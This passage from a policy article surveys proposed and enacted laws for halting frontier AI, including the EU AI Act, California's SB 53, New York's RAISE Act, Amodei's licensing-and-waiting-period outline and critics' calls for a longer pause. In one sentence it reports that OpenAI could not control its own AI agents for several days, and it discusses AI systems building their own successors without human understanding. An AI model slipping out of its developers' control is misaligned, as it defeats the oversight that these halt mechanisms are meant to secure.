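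That power covers models on the European market. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't have let the Commission halt an internal test of models that OpenAI never planned to release. Another part of the Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez objects that such rules rarely specify who may press the button, when they may press it, or what counts as a safe state.

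California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can't order a halt under the law, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own framework. So a company that promised in its framework to pause could be fined for carrying on, though the fine would be small for a company of Anthropic's size. The law also gives companies some reason not to make such promises.

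New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that rule. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to regulating shutdowns. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

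Congress hasn't created a federal system for halting AI. The name of a bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, illustrates Perez's main complaint about this debate. A switch is a piece of engineering, and lawmakers still have to decide who may use it, what evidence would justify using it, and who is accountable if it is used wrongly or too late.

Perez proposes three legal changes to make halts work. Companies would have to maintain a stop mechanism at every point where somebody could halt an AI agent. Officials would have emergency authority to order a stop through the computers and networks a system runs on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. Because some stops will fail anyway, he wants essential services to have fallbacks that don't rely on AI.

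The infrastructure power would be useful when a company can't control its own agents, as OpenAI couldn't for several days in July. But officials would also be tempted to use it against a company that had annoyed the White House. The right to evidence is less open to such misuse, and it would have helped more with the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Anthropic changed its view of what governments should be able to stop during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported letting the government block the release of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warned against overly broad powers. In October, the company reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics said the bill let technology firms decide how many deaths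 were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

Amodei's November essay went much further. It outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block any release or internal training that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". In *AI*, a newsletter essay on who will write the rules, Parekh (2026) describes this as close to a licence to train, because an agency could act even without an imminent danger.

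The outline also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without people understanding the result. Unlike the power to block training, the wait would apply automatically, so nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. Evaluators would need to check compliance from inside the company, because outsiders can't see which model helped with an experiment.

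Amodei would rather slow development further with rules that block a model when its capabilities outgrow its safeguards than with limits on the computing power used for research. Companies could then earn permission to continue by making their models safer. But an agency would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, a judgment Anthropic struggled to make for biological weapons under its own policy.

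David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for a company shaping regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge has some basis, because Anthropic can afford auditors and risk assessments more easily than a small competitor can, and its October draft would have limited the government's power four months after officials shut down two of its models. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also noted a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

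The November plan is harder to explain as self-interest. It would let officials stop Anthropic's own training and make the company wait before using its best models for research. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law, and wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. Exempting smaller developers from the most expensive requirements would answer much of the remaining objection.

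Political misuse is a more serious concern, because officials halted Fable 5 without publishing their evidence. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor, but still prefers government control to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. An emergency order with a fixed expiry date, like the sixty-day orders under the Clean Air Act, would let officials act quickly while limiting how long they could keep a mistaken halt in place without defending it.

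Congress has considered weaker and stronger proposals. A House draft from June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A September draft would have let the federal government block models but would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If Congress passed the September draft, the country would depend more on a single federal agency's willingness to act.

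Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but the president can veto their bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for lighter rules that address the main dangers without sacrificing innovation.

### People who want a longer halt

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own plan hours after Amodei's. They called for shared limits on AI's capabilities, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh points out that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, so a company could presumably ignore the limits if its rivals did.

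Other critics think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Mowshowitz supports much of it but considers the safety standards that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

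They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time safety work needs. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while they think the work will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. An American law alone can't provide that much time without ending the lead, and it might encourage companies to move work abroad.

The waiting period alone wouldn't provide even Amodei's year or two. The AI Futures Project estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Most of the extra time would have to come from an agency willing to block models and keep them blocked.
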